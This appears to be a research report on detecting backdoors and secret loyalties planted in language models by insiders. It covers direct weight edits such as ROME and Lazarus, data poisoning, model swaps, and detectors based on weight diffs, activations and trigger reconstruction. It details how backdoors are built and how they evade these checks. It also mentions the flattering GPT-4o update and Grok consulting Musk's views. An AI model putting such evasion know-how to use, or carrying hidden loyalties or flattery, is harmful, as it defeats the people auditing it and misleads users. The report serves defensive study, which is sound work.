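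AlphaEdit was not designed to conceal edits, yet it defeated a detector that works well on cruder ones. This is some evidence that more precise editing makes tampering harder to find in the weights as well as in behaviour. The evidence is limited because it comes from one detector on two models, and a detector that did not rely on edits being forceful might do better.

Youssef and colleagues did not test an editor who knew about EditScope and tried to defeat it. The closest experiment is in *Reverse-Engineering Model Editing on Language Models* (2026), by Sun, Luo and colleagues, who were worried about privacy. If a developer edits a model to remove somebody's phone number, the change in the weights can reveal whose number it was. Sun, Luo and colleagues showed that an observer with the weights from before and after the edit could identify the subject, then developed decoys that mislead the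 observer while the edit still works. An insider could misuse these decoys, but the observer in that study had both versions of the model, and nobody appears to have tried the decoys against EditScope.

### A backdoor in fewer than ten neurons

An attacker gains far more from controlling an AI agent that can run commands on a computer than from planting a false fact. In *Lazare, veni foras*, a Microsoft study, Zeng, Severi and colleagues (2026) planted backdoors that give an attacker this control, using a method they call Lazarus. They assumed the attacker could write to the weights before deployment but could not control the software around the model. For companies that keep their models private, they name an employee with write access as the threat to guard against.

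The edit changes only a few neurons in the last feed-forward layer. Each neuron adds one output vector when it detects a particular pattern in the incoming vector. The researchers chose neurons that contributed almost nothing to normal predictions. In Nemotron-Terminal-8B, seven of more than 12,000 were enough. The edited model produced the attacker's command in at least 98.8 per cent of recorded test runs that contained the trigger and in none of the others. When the researchers let the model write freely, one version produced the command in about 3 of 2,169 runs without the trigger, so a large enough test might have caught it by chance.

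Ordinary benchmarks gave little sign of the edits. The researchers made two edited versions of another model, Qwen3.6-27B, each with a different kind of trigger. On the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition, the clean model averaged 61.7 per cent and the edited versions 57.5 and 60.4 per cent. Scores on the 2026 competition hardly changed. Of 88 command-line tasks, the clean model completed 41 and each edited version completed 37. Each model attempted each task only once, so a difference of four could easily be chance, and a tester would have no reason to suspect a backdoor.

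### Why the same structure exposes it

Zeng and colleagues argue that the structure that makes the attack possible also makes it detectable. A handful of neurons must outweigh everything else the model was about to write, and must do so separately for each token of the command. That takes large weights. They prove a version of this for edits that use exactly one neuron per token. Every edited neuron must then satisfy

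‖g‖ · ‖u‖ · ‖d‖ ≥ γ / √(‖h₁‖⁴ + … + ‖h_P‖⁴)

- *g* and *u* are the two weight vectors with which the neuron reads its input, and *d* is the one with which it writes its output. The double bars stand for length.
- *h₁* to *h_P* are the vectors that reach the layer at each of the command's *P* tokens.
- *γ* measures how strongly the edit writes. To find it, put what the edit adds at each token into the columns of a matrix. The smallest singular value of that matrix must be at least *γ*.

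*P* neurons can write in at most *P* independent directions. If the command needs all *P* directions, every neuron must be active and strong enough to supply the direction that would be missing without it. A checker who flagged every neuron above some threshold would find all *P* of them if *γ* were high enough, and would raise no false alarms if every ordinary neuron fell below the threshold.

Neither condition is certain to hold in a real model. The researchers assume a value for *γ*, and ordinary neurons can have large weights too. The guarantee for any one neuron also weakens when the work is spread across more neurons, although Zeng and colleagues note that this does not show detection would get worse.

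The researchers' working detector combines five measurements of the last feed-forward layer, including how unusual the size of a neuron's weights is and how directly its output favours a single token. Three are based on the researchers' knowledge of how Lazarus builds an edit, and the other two on features a language model checked when they had it study the problem. In the test, the first three alone caught 80 per cent of edited checkpoints. The other two alone caught 91.4 per cent but wrongly flagged 32.3 per cent of clean checkpoints. All five together also caught 91.4 per cent, with a false positive rate of 9.7 per cent.

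Those percentages represent 32 of 35 edited checkpoints and 3 of 31 clean ones. With so few clean models, the actual false positive rate could plausibly be between about 2 and 26 per cent. Even the measured rate would be a burden for a developer that produces new checkpoints every week.

The bigger limitation is that every edited model in the test closely resembled models the detector had been trained on. All 114 edited checkpoints came from applying Lazarus to three base models with different settings, and the researchers divided them at random between training and testing. The detector may also have learned some peculiarities of the three base models, since most of the clean checkpoints were other models. Zeng and colleagues say that tests on other families of edits are still needed. They did not test edits adjusted to get past the detector, and the theorem suggests only that an attacker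 making such adjustments would face a trade-off between strength and concealment.

### Language models as auditors

A detector built for one attack reveals little about others, but a general-purpose language model might detect unfamiliar attacks because it can choose what to look for. Zeng and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 one full checkpoint at a time, with up to two hours for each. These auditors could inspect the checkpoint's weights and run it, but had no clean copy and no hint about the attack. They could label each checkpoint tampered with, clean or undetermined.

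| Auditor | Checkpoints | Judged edited | Judged clean | No decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 114 edited | 83 | 0 | 31 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 103 clean | 1 | 0 | 102 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 114 edited | 64 | 47 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 103 clean | 2 | 96 | 5 |

Both auditors were nearly always right when they flagged a checkpoint, but neither could reliably establish that one was clean. Astra never called any checkpoint clean, so a developer that required its approval would release none of them. About a third of the checkpoints that Opus 5.5 called clean contained a backdoor. That share would be much lower if backdoors were rare, but Opus 5.5 would still miss about two in five backdoors.

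Bulut observed in the same month that nobody had tested a language model on enough clean fine-tuned models to bound how often it wrongly flags them from their weights alone. The 103 clean checkpoints here partly address this, although these auditors could run the model as well as read its weights.

In an earlier trial, Zeng and colleagues gave an edited checkpoint to one session of an older model, Claude Opus 5, and a clean checkpoint to another. The first session found all seven altered neurons, but its instructions had included an example that happened to name one of them. The second session raised a false alarm. It found attention piling up on one token, which occurs naturally in language models, and attributed this to tampering.

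### Searching for the trigger

Another approach is to look for the phrase that sets a backdoor off. In February 2026, Microsoft released research on a scanner that does this for models whose weights are available. It relies on three signs:

- When the trigger is present, the model's attention treats it separately from the rest of the prompt, and the output often becomes much more predictable.
- Backdoored models tend to memorise the examples that someone used to train the backdoor, and will repeat parts of them if prompted with special formatting tokens.
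- Part of a trigger, or a corrupted version of it, often works too.

The scanner extracts memorised text from the model, looks for suspicious fragments and ranks them by how well they fit these signs. It needs no extra training or assumptions about what the backdoor does. Microsoft tested it on models with 270 million to 14 billion weights and reports a low false positive rate.

Trigger reconstruction works best when the trigger produces one fixed response. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the method reconstructed a working trigger in most of six models backdoored to write insecure code, a response that varies. It also warns that the method may miss triggers that depend on context and backdoors that an attacker has trained to ignore inputs that almost match the trigger.

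*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the assumption about memorised text on a model whose trigger was a style of writing, one showing an obsessive interest in a fictional franchise, instead of a fixed phrase. Of 512 texts that the model wrote without a prompt, only one was related to the backdoor, and that text would not have triggered it. The paper did not test the whole scanner on this model.

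Direct edits pose a more basic problem for the scanner. An insider who uses ROME does not train the model on poisoned examples, so the model may have no memorised examples for the scanner to find. Microsoft designed the scanner for backdoors introduced through training, and its announcement does not describe any tests on direct edits.

### What TrojAI found over several years

The longest series of tests comes from TrojAI, a programme that the US intelligence research agency IARPA started in 2020. Research teams submitted detectors, and independent testers ran them on hidden collections of clean and backdoored models. The programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), distinguishes two main approaches. Weight analysis looks for statistical anomalies in the weights. It was fast and did well on small models when the checker had a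 reference set, but became much less effective as models grew. Trigger inversion works backwards from the model to a trigger, as Microsoft's scanner does. It was slower but arguably more successful, especially on the larger models of the later rounds.

A 2024 round of tests on language models gives reason for caution about the figures for Lazarus, because a perfect score on one family of backdoors did not guarantee a good score on a slightly different one. The backdoors in the official test models worked more than 95 per cent of the time, and the best detectors from four teams separated these models from the clean ones perfectly. The testers then ran the same four detectors on 12 models whose backdoors worked less reliably. Performance varied widely, and in the worst case it fell to roughly the level of guessing. Twelve models is a small sample, though, and in an earlier round on question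 answering most detectors did almost as well on weaker backdoors.

Reese and colleagues also found that detectors often overfitted to the models they were trained on, and that many were very sensitive to details such as how long a model had been trained. Clean models also caused false alarms, because training can leave a model with accidental weaknesses that look like backdoors. For example, an image classifier whose training images show cows only on grass may respond to grass as if it were a trigger. The report calls traditional detection methods obsolete for today's largest language models and says they require too much computation to run.

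TrojAI also left open how well detection works against an informed attacker. Reese and colleagues list sophisticated and adaptive attacks among the subjects that need further work, along with models that have more than 7 billion weights.

### When the insider can run the detector

An outsider who plants a backdoor usually has to guess how a company will check for it, but an employee may have the detector's code and could run it on an altered checkpoint before anyone else sees the file. A detection rate measured on edits that weren't designed to evade the detector is weak evidence of how often it would catch edits that someone has revised until they pass.

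A developer could keep the detector away from the people who can write to the weights. This is difficult because the engineers who understand the weights well enough to build a detector can often write to them too. Using several unrelated detectors would help if the insider had access to only some of them. In TrojAI, combinations of detectors from different teams did better than combinations from a single team, although the gains on held-out models were uneven.

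An insider can test an edit only against detectors that exist when they make it. This gives an advantage to a developer that keeps the checkpoint, because the developer can examine it again with better tools a year later. By then, however, the model may have been in use for most of that year.

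## Finding an edit by comparing the model with a trusted earlier version

Unlike most outside users, a developer normally still has the checkpoint from before the alteration, so someone checking for tampering there can compare the two sets of weights. Software engineers similarly review code by reading the changed lines instead of the whole program. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) draws this comparison between code review and the practice researchers call model diffing.

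The comparison depends on the earlier checkpoint being clean. If an insider planted a backdoor before the developer saved that checkpoint, both versions contain it, and subtracting one from the other cancels it out.

### What subtraction leaves

For a ROME edit, the weight difference is the rank-one matrix that the editor added. Its singular value decomposition has only one nonzero component, as in the two-by-two example, and the model's other matrices are unchanged. If the file stores weights at low precision, rounding adds small errors to the difference. The checker learns which layer the editor changed, which input direction triggers the edit and which output direction it adds. Unlike EditScope, this method needs no practice edits and no guess about how the edit was made.

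Subtracting the trusted version's weights should also expose gentler edits. EditScope failed on AlphaEdit because the edit was not among the strongest components of the altered matrix, but subtraction removes the original content that can obscure a weak edit. In *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs*, Tanveer (2026) assumed an attacker who could rewrite an open model's weights, and changed about 0.0002 per cent of the weights in Phi-2, or roughly 5,600 out of 2.8 billion. On eight test prompts, the altered model's most likely next token matched the original's at every position checked, but comparing the two sets of weights still showed a large outlier.

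Ordinary training changes a model's weights very differently from an edit. Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, compared public checkpoints from before and after each stage of training. Supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, left only 6 to 15 per cent of the weights unchanged. Reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers, left 68.5 to 96 per cent unchanged, but the changes had more than 99 per cent of the highest possible rank in the four models for which the researchers report it. Counting altered weights is a poor way to tell an edit from training, because a ROME edit can alter every number in a matrix and still have rank one, while reinforcement learning may alter a fifth of the numbers and have nearly full rank.

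An edit is harder to find when the same update also contains an approved fine-tune. Suppose the fine-tune's strongest component has strength *f* and someone has added a rank-one edit of strength *e*. The strongest component of the combined difference then has strength at least *e* − *f*. If *e* is more than twice *f*, this exceeds anything the fine-tune could have produced alone, and a checker who knows roughly how strong such fine-tunes are will notice. The checker is not guaranteed to notice a weaker edit, which may be mixed in with thousands of approved components.

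### Watching for the changed directions

One response is to keep the strongest components of the change from the earlier version and watch for inputs that activate them. Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, used this method to look for backdoors that make a model comply with harmful requests. For each of two matrices in every layer, they kept the 20 strongest output directions of the change. While the model handled ordinary conversations, they recorded how closely its internal vectors lined up with each direction, and they flagged any input whose alignment fell outside the range seen so far.

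In eight of nine set-ups, this comparison caught between 93 and 100 per cent of the answers to prompts with a trigger. In the ninth it caught 67 per cent, probably because the trigger words were also common in the ordinary conversations. False positive rates stayed below 1 per cent. On five of the models, a method based only on observed behaviour caught between 0.3 and 32 per cent at a false positive rate of 2 per cent.

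False alarms become rarer as the number of clean inputs grows. After *n* − 1 clean inputs, the next one has about a 1 in *n* chance of setting a new maximum along any given direction, and the same chance of setting a new minimum. With *t* directions, the chance of a false alarm is therefore at most about 2*t*/*n*. A model with 32 layers would have 1,280 directions, so it would take 256,000 inputs to reduce this limit to 1 per cent.

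That makes the method better suited to monitoring a model in heavy use than to deciding whether to release one. Zhong and Raghunathan point out that it also cannot find a backdoor whose trigger never appears in the traffic. If an insider waited a year to use a trigger, the method would miss the backdoor for that year, although it might still catch the first use.

### Bulut's one-page summary

Bulut tested whether a reviewer could reach a verdict on an update before release, from the weight difference and a brief of a few sentences on what the update should change. In his scenario, a team trusts its base model and writes the brief, and an outside supplier delivers the fine-tuned version. An insider would be harder to deal with than this supplier, since an insider might be able to alter the base model or the brief too.

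A fixed script turns the weight difference into one page of text without running any text through either model. It produces two tables of 40 rows:

- One table lists the vocabulary tokens that line up best with the strongest directions of change across all the layers.
- The other covers only the feed-forward part of the last layer. The script feeds it the vectors of 115 tokens taken from example answers, once with the old weights and once with the new, and lists the tokens that the update promotes most at each one.

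The page also shows how many of the team's own clean fine-tunes have the same effect. One row showed that a backdoored update promoted "invalid" at the token "test", and that none of 22 clean fine-tunes did. Every host name in the examples ended in ".test", so a reader could infer that the model would sometimes send requests to addresses ending in ".invalid". The page cannot show when this would happen, because the script is never given the trigger.

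GPT-6 Astra then read the page, the brief and six example tasks. It estimated the probability that the update did something relevant to security that the brief did not cover, and anything above 50 per cent counted as a flag. Bulut made 1,520 fine-tunes of Gemma 3 270M, a small open model, and left out 58 that had not learned what they were supposed to. The main results under a brief that allowed no change of host were:

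| Update | Flagged |
|---|---|
| Clean full fine-tune | 7 of 320 |
| Redirect to ".invalid", full fine-tune | 40 of 47 |
| Redirect to a destination not used in designing the page | 14 of 16 |
| Redirect to a look-alike domain | 11 of 16 |
| Extra request to another host | 6 of 15 |
| One character of the host name changed | 0 of 12 |
| Harmful rules proposed by another language model | 2 of 16 |
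| Redirect to ".invalid", adapter | 0 of 48 |

For the backdoor that Bulut designed the page around, this is a good result. The LLM described the change correctly in all 40 cases. When Bulut removed the rows that showed the redirect, the LLM flagged none of the 47 pages. When he removed the same number of other rows, it flagged 41, so its verdicts depended on the rows showing the redirect. Detection was weaker when fewer training examples were poisoned, falling from 15 of 16 updates at 22 per cent to 11 of 16 at 4 per cent. The lower rows of the table are discouraging, however, because a real attacker has no reason to choose the backdoor for which the page works best.

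The LLM may not have added much either. A short script that looked for a new word at a host or path token also flagged 40 of the 47, though it wrongly flagged 26 of the 320 clean updates. Averaged over several comparisons, the LLM was right 92.8 per cent of the time and the script 88.8 per cent, a difference that chance could explain. In a small trial on a billion-weight model, the LLM flagged all nine backdoored updates and none of the 27 clean ones. The script flagged 17 of the clean ones, but it was still using the threshold chosen for the smaller model. The LLM's main advantage may be that it doesn't need retuning for each model.

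Running the model worked better than reading its weights. Bulut ran both versions on the six example tasks and their answers, without any trigger, and listed the tokens that the update had made at least twice as likely. With that list, the same LLM flagged 46 of the 47 backdoored full fine-tunes, up from 40, though that improvement could be chance. It also flagged 41 of 48 backdoored adapters, with one false alarm among 48 clean ones, a result that chance could not explain.

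The weight page failed on the adapters because they changed only the attention parts of the model. The last feed-forward layer stayed the same, so the second table was empty. This failure does not show that adapters are unreadable, and other researchers have built detectors specifically for them.

Running the model without the trigger revealed signs of the backdoor because training on the poisoned examples had made "invalid" somewhat more likely everywhere, though not enough for the model to write it. This was a side effect of how Bulut made the backdoors, and an attacker who knew about the check might try to remove it. He did not test any attackers who knew about either method.

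### A clean twin

Bulut's earlier trials suggest that the choice of comparison matters a great deal. He gave a language model the weights of the models being tested and let it write its own analysis code. When it saw a backdoored fine-tune beside a clean version of the same fine-tune, it picked the backdoored one in all 17 pairs. When it judged the models one at a time, it flagged only 2 of 17.

An outside customer rarely has a trusted model that should be nearly identical to the one it is checking. A developer could make one by repeating the approved training on data it trusts, or by replaying a logged edit, and then compare the two.

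How well a comparison works also depends on the tools available. Goworek and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra the weights of two small language models as plain text, told it that one was poisoned, and did not let it use code. It identified the poisoned model in 10 of 10 runs when that model had been trained separately from the start. When the poisoned model was the clean model with a little extra training, which is closer to what an insider would do, it was right in 7 of 10 runs, and guessing would do at least that well about one time in six. It did no better than chance on pairs of adapters in which one had a backdoor, and it never identified a trigger.

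### Comparing activations

A checker with both versions can also run them on the same text and compare their activations, the internal vectors they compute as they read it. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, did this with 10,000 passages of random web text and averaged the difference at each of the first five tokens. They then translated the averages into words. For a model trained on false facts about baking cakes, the words included "culinary", although the passages had nothing to do with baking. They also added the averages back into the fine-tuned model as it wrote, which exaggerated what the training had taught it.

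Researchers tested 33 models trained on narrow subjects, with 1 to 32 billion weights. A language-model agent that received the results of comparing each model with its earlier version, and could send the models five prompts, identified the general aim of the training in 91 per cent of cases. An agent that could only chat with the models managed 39 per cent, even with 50 prompts.

The trace was still detectable within a much larger change. For some of the models, Minder and colleagues replaced the earlier version with one from before any chat training, so that the difference covered both that training and the narrow fine-tune. The agent did about as well as before. But the trace weakened considerably when they added a tenth as much unrelated text to the narrow training data. With equal amounts, the agent's average score never rose above the mark for naming the general topic. Adding unrelated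 text also made some models learn the false facts less well.

All of these models learned through training. A direct edit that responds only to one person's name would probably have little effect on how the model processes random web text, because the name would rarely appear there. Random prompts fail to expose the edit for the same reason. Subtracting the trusted version's weights from the model's is the better test for such an edit.

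### Evading one comparison or the other

*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) tests comparisons of weights, activations and outputs on the same backdoored models, all made from a base model with 4 billion weights. Each method produced a ranked list of words. The best weight comparison put a word that revealed the backdoor in its top ten in 11 of 12 tests. The exception, which is also the paper's closest case to a secret loyalty, was a model trained to disparage Elon Musk whenever a prompt was about him. There, the first disparaging word ranked 20th. The researchers chose the revealing words in advance, so these figures measure how informative the lists are, not how often an auditor would find the backdoor.

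Petrowitsch and colleagues then made versions intended to evade detection. Some left almost no trace when the model ran on ordinary text. For these, the activation and output comparisons missed most of the backdoors they had previously found, while the weight comparison still worked. Other versions hid the backdoor from the weight comparison, but not from the methods that run the model. No single method withstood both kinds of evasion, and they advise auditors to compare weights and also use methods that run the model. It remains open whether one backdoor could evade both at once.

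For every backdoored model, Petrowitsch and colleagues also trained a clean control on the same prompts, trigger included, but with normal answers. In the adapter experiment, no method could tell the two apart. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a way to find trigger words in the weight difference using only clean fine-tunes as a reference. Petrowitsch and colleagues, who used a different method, found that triggers often ranked just as high in their clean controls, since a model learns to recognize any phrase that recurs in its training. A checker would still have to try each candidate trigger and see what the model does.

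### How edit frequency affects false alarms

Even a good detector becomes hard to use if a developer changes its models often. The illustration below uses Bulut's rates for full fine-tunes, where the reviewer flags 40 of 47 tampered updates (85 per cent) and 7 of 320 clean ones (2.2 per cent). The numbers of updates are invented, and the illustration assumes that exactly one update in the year is malicious.

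| | 500 updates a year | 4 updates a year |
|---|---|---|
| Clean updates | 499 | 3 |
| Clean updates flagged, on average | 10.9 | 0.07 |
| Chance that the tampered update is flagged | 85% | 85% |
| Share of flags that are malicious | 7% | 93% |

The 7 per cent is 0.85 / (0.85 + 10.9). With 500 updates, the security team would investigate about 13 innocent engineers for each guilty one, and might well stop taking the flags seriously. It would get a false alarm only about once every 15 years with four updates.

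The comparison assumes that an insider attacks once a year however many updates there are. This seems reasonable, because one successful change may be all the insider needs. If each update instead had the same chance of being malicious, say 1 in 500, 7 per cent of flags would be malicious under either schedule. The developer with four updates would still be better off, because it would have few enough flags to investigate each one thoroughly.

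The false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.17 per cent for half of the flagged updates to be malicious at 500 updates a year. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a detector met that rate, testers would have to run it on about 1,750 clean models without a false alarm, more than five times the 320 used for Bulut's figure.

Asking the same reviewer again would not help. Bulut repeated 31 reviews and got the same verdict every time, and most of the false alarms he rechecked recurred when the reviewer was given a different brief, because the cause was in the page the reviewer read. A second check based on other evidence is more promising. Requiring flags from both the weights and the model's outputs would still catch 83 per cent of tampering (39 of his 47 backdoored updates). The output check wrongly flagged 1 of 160 clean updates, so if the two checks made their mistakes independently,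 requiring both flags would reduce false alarms from about 11 a year to one in 15 years. The real reduction would probably be smaller, because an unusual but honest update may look odd in both checks.

### Small edits and bundled releases

These rates are for full fine-tunes, in which every update changes nearly all the weights it can. If a developer's 500 updates each corrected one fact instead, a program could check that only the expected matrix had changed and that the difference had rank one. Nobody seems to have measured how often such a check would reject an honest edit, but the rate should be far below 2.2 per cent. Frequent editing therefore makes tampering hardest to detect when the individual changes are large and spread across many weights.

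Bundling many changes into one release cuts the number of reviews but makes each one harder. Petrowitsch and colleagues warn that their tests made detection easier, because the backdoor accounted for 20 to 50 per cent of the training examples. In a large and mostly legitimate fine-tune, the strongest components would reflect the legitimate part, and the backdoor could rank below them. The results on activations suggest that how changes are bundled also matters, since a narrow change made in its own stage at the end stayed readable, while one mixed into a broader training run became less readable.

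A developer can release changes together and still review them separately, provided it keeps the checkpoints in between. Weight differences add up:

W₃ − W₀ = (W₁ − W₀) + (W₂ − W₁) + (W₃ − W₂)

Here *W₀* is the last release, *W₃* is the new one, and the other two are the checkpoints between them. A checker can examine each term on the right against the request that led to it. For direct edits, the checker can also subtract all the approved changes from the total. Nobody approved whatever remains, apart from rounding. Comparing each release with a much older checkpoint is also worthwhile, in case a harmful change has built up over several updates that each looked harmless.

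### What the change was supposed to be

Even a perfect account of how the two models differ would not tell a reviewer whether the change was allowed. Bulut showed this by giving the LLM the same 47 backdoored updates with different briefs. It flagged 40 when the team had asked for no change of host, 42 when the team had approved a redirect to a different domain, and only 1 when the team had approved exactly this redirect. It gave the right verdict under all three briefs for 39 of the updates. In the small trial on the larger model, the LLM still flagged two of nine updates after the team had approved the redirect, because it also detected an apparent second change.

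A written statement of what an update is meant to change also helps catch accidental changes. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model excessively flattering. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* suggests that comparing the versions could have revealed this before release. A reviewer would only have needed to see that nobody had asked for the change, whether it was sabotage or a mistake.

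A more specific brief gives more protection. Bulut's standard brief ruled out changes to the hosts that the model contacts, which directed the LLM towards exactly what his main backdoor did. If a team writes only "improve the model's code", almost any change could pass as intended. For correcting a single fact, a useful brief would name the subject, the old answer, the new answer and the matrix to change. A tester could then ask directly about the subject and the facts around it, where the damage from one edit is concentrated, instead of relying on random prompts.

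Bulut assumes that the brief is correct. Inside a company, the engineer who makes a change may also write the brief, and a dishonest engineer could describe the harmful effect as a feature or word the brief vaguely enough to cover it. The brief is a reliable standard only if the person who wants the change writes it before the work begins and the engineer cannot alter it afterwards.

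## Tampering through training instead of direct editing

Comparing two versions of a model works best when the harmful change is separate from the approved one. An insider can combine them by altering what the model is trained on, so that approved training produces the harmful behaviour. The brief can then be accurate, the logs show a training run that somebody really requested, and the difference in weights looks like the result of that run. If this works as well as direct editing, making models harder to edit would do little to protect a developer.

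### What poisoning takes

Researchers call this data poisoning, and it needs little data to plant a backdoor with a fixed trigger. Banerjee and Aarne cite an experiment by Anthropic researchers in which 250 malicious documents backdoored models with 600 million to 13 billion weights. They also describe a 2025 case in which a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator put text in public code repositories. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its R1 model on that text, and users could then get past the model's safeguards.

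An insider can tamper more effectively by poisoning the data for post-training, the later stages that turn a raw model into an assistant. Most of this data is private. The insider can also read the code that filters it and write examples that pass. Banerjee and Aarne think developers expect attacks to come from the web, and so probably vet this data less strictly than public text.

| | Direct edit | Poisoned post-training data | Poisoned public text |
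|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Write access to a stored checkpoint | Write access to private datasets | None |
| Precision | One fact or one trigger, which the insider can test at once | Depends on how the model generalises from the examples | Also depends on what the filters let through |
| Cost | One example for a ROME edit; under two dollars when an AI agent backdoors a small model | Under 1,000 examples for a fixed trigger; about 60,000 conversations for a narrow loyalty | About 250 documents for a simple backdoor |
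| Traces | A file whose weights differ from the approved version | The examples, if the developer keeps them, and a weight difference like that of ordinary training | The documents, on the web and in the developer's copy |

The direct edits described so far planted a false fact or a fixed response to a trigger. A secret loyalty has to work across many situations, and the experiments that have produced one used training. The tools that make a model easy to edit may therefore not help an insider much with this most serious kind of tampering.

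A direct edit has a timing advantage over tampering through training, because an attacker can make it after the main training is finished. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* (Banerjee, 2026) imagines an attacker who plants a loyalty in month nine of a year's training. The remaining three months of legitimate training might erase that loyalty. However, developers keep updating models after release, and those updates might also erase a direct edit.

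An insider with write access can also train a copy of the model in private and overwrite the stored checkpoint with it. Banerjee and Aarne call this a model swap and are more worried about it than about edits to individual weights. The swap leaves no poisoned examples in the developer's datasets, but the stored file no longer matches anything the logged training produced. Banerjee and Aarne propose checksums, a form of hash, as the defence.

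### Whether direct edits leave clearer signs

Banerjee and Aarne rank direct changes to the weights below poisoning because they expect such changes to be easy to detect, but their examples, zeroed and noisy weights, are crude sabotage. Developers log the validation loss with each checkpoint. This loss measures how badly the model predicts text set aside for testing, so added noise would make it jump.

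A precise edit barely changes the average loss. If it changes the model's behaviour on one passage in a million and adds 10 to the loss there, the average rises by 0.00001, which is too small to notice on a chart. The Lazarus backdoors also hardly changed benchmark scores.

*Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues, 2026) tests this more directly, although on image classifiers. The attacker in the study trains models for customers and then alters the weights of one layer. In seven of eight tests on vision transformers, accuracy on ordinary images fell by at most one percentage point. ResNet18, an older design, lost between three and nine points in six of eight tests, a drop that a developer with good logs would probably notice. Neural Cleanse, a standard tool that searches for triggers, flagged none of the 16 models.

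The checkers in that study had no clean copy of the model. A developer that has one can subtract its weights from the current model's and see what a direct edit changed. Banerjee and Aarne are therefore right about developers that keep and compare old checkpoints, but not for the reason they give. An insider at such a developer has good reason to prefer poisoning, because approved training gives the change an innocent explanation. If a developer never compares checkpoints, a direct edit may well be safer for the insider, since it leaves no poisoned examples to find.

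Their ranking also covers every kind of attacker. They consider foreign states the most likely attackers, and an outsider without access to the weights has to poison public data or recruit an insider. That is a good reason to rank poisoning first overall, but it is weak evidence of which route an employee with write access would choose.

### Auditing models with a secret loyalty

In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) built the first test models with narrow secret loyalties. They assumed an attacker who controls a fine-tuning run. They trained adapters on 60,237 synthetic conversations for three sizes of the open model Qwen2.5 (1.5, 7 and 32 billion weights). The models encourage extreme acts, such as political violence, when a user holds extreme views that would benefit one particular politician. Otherwise they behave like ordinary assistants.

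The models showed the loyalty in 70.0, 69.5 and 70.0 per cent of new conversations that met this condition, from the smallest model to the largest. They showed it in at most 2.5 per cent of conversations where the condition was missing, and in at most 1 per cent of those that involved a different politician.

Lamerton and Roger then audited the models without looking at their weights. They used five fixed techniques:

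- asking the model directly about its loyalties
- writing the start of its answer
- writing the start of its private reasoning
- having it continue raw text outside the chat format
- letting it write both sides of a conversation

Each technique had ten prompts, run three times each, at several levels of knowledge. The researchers checked every apparent detection by hand.

| Level | What the auditor knows | Answers that revealed the loyalty |
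|---|---|---|
| 1 | Models can have hidden objectives | 0% |
| 2 | Models can have secret loyalties | 0% |
| 3 | As level 2, plus the condition that activates this one | 0% |
| 4 | As level 2, plus the politician it favours | 0 to 17%, depending on model and technique |
| 5 | Both the condition and the politician | 18%, against 4 to 8% when auditors named other politicians |

The zeros cover 1,350 answers from the three main models. It helped to know whom the loyalty served, but knowing when it would appear made no difference. Petri, an automated auditor that holds whole conversations with a model, could not reliably tell the loyal models from untouched ones at the first four levels. At level 5, human readers found loyal behaviour in 40 to 50 per cent of Petri's conversations with the trained models. But they also found loyal-looking answers in 70 per cent of its conversations with the untouched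 1.5-billion-weight model, so even a well-informed auditor needs clean models for comparison.

The level 4 results are better for the auditor than the percentages suggest, because the percentages count individual answers. Direct questions revealed the loyalty in 3, 5 and 3 of 30 answers for the three model sizes, and produced no confirmed detections in the untouched models. An auditor who guessed the politician correctly and asked 30 questions would have received at least three revealing answers from every tampered model.

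That advantage shrank when the poisoned conversations made up a smaller share of the training data. Lamerton and Roger trained three more models with shares of 12.5, 6.25 and 3.125 per cent. The loyalty still appeared in 55.5 to 64.5 per cent of the cases that should activate it, but direct questions at level 4 revealed it in only 2 of 90 answers.

Reading the training data worked better. A language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, rated how concerning 100 random conversations from each mixture were, on a scale from 1 to 5. It gave the top rating to seven conversations from the first mixture, five of which were poisoned. The second mixture had three poisoned conversations among five with the top rating, and the third had one among three. The three samples should have contained about 22 poisoned conversations in total, so the model gave its top rating to roughly 40 per cent of them. It also gave that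 rating to two ordinary conversations from each mixture.

This would be enough to catch this particular attack. A developer can monitor far more than 100 conversations, and a single one that urges violence on a named politician's behalf should start an investigation. Less obvious data might get through. Banerjee and Aarne describe an attack called Phantom Transfer, in which a language model failed to filter out the poisoned examples even though the researchers had told it exactly how the attack worked. They also describe backdoors that a model infers from its training, so neither the trigger nor the harmful behaviour appears in any example.

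More ambitious behaviour may at least require more training data. For comparison, Lamerton and Roger gave the 7-billion-weight model a simple backdoor, a fixed phrase that makes it profess love for the politician. The backdoor worked every time after 896 examples, whereas the loyalty needed the full set of about 60,000 to reach 70 per cent. They did not test any method that reads the weights, though they think such methods might do better.

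### The case that defenders have an advantage

The loyalty in these experiments is narrow, and the larger worry is models that look for ways to help somebody in everything they do. In *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a position paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, Kwon and colleagues (2026) want researchers to prioritize secret loyalties. Their summary of the paper, *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, classifies each loyalty by how wide a range of situations activates it and how freely the model chooses what to do. The closest case in a deployed model is Grok 4, which in July 2025 consulted Elon Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions. Its developer, xAI, said this was unintended.

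Kwon and colleagues are fairly optimistic because a secret loyalty always serves somebody in particular (the "principal"), which gives defenders something definite to look for. They also list problems with present defences. A model may detect that it is being tested. Signs of loyalty inside the model may be hard to distinguish from ordinary knowledge about a person. An insider may also corrupt the monitoring system. Kwon and colleagues cite research in which 32 poisoned examples were enough to backdoor a safety classifier.

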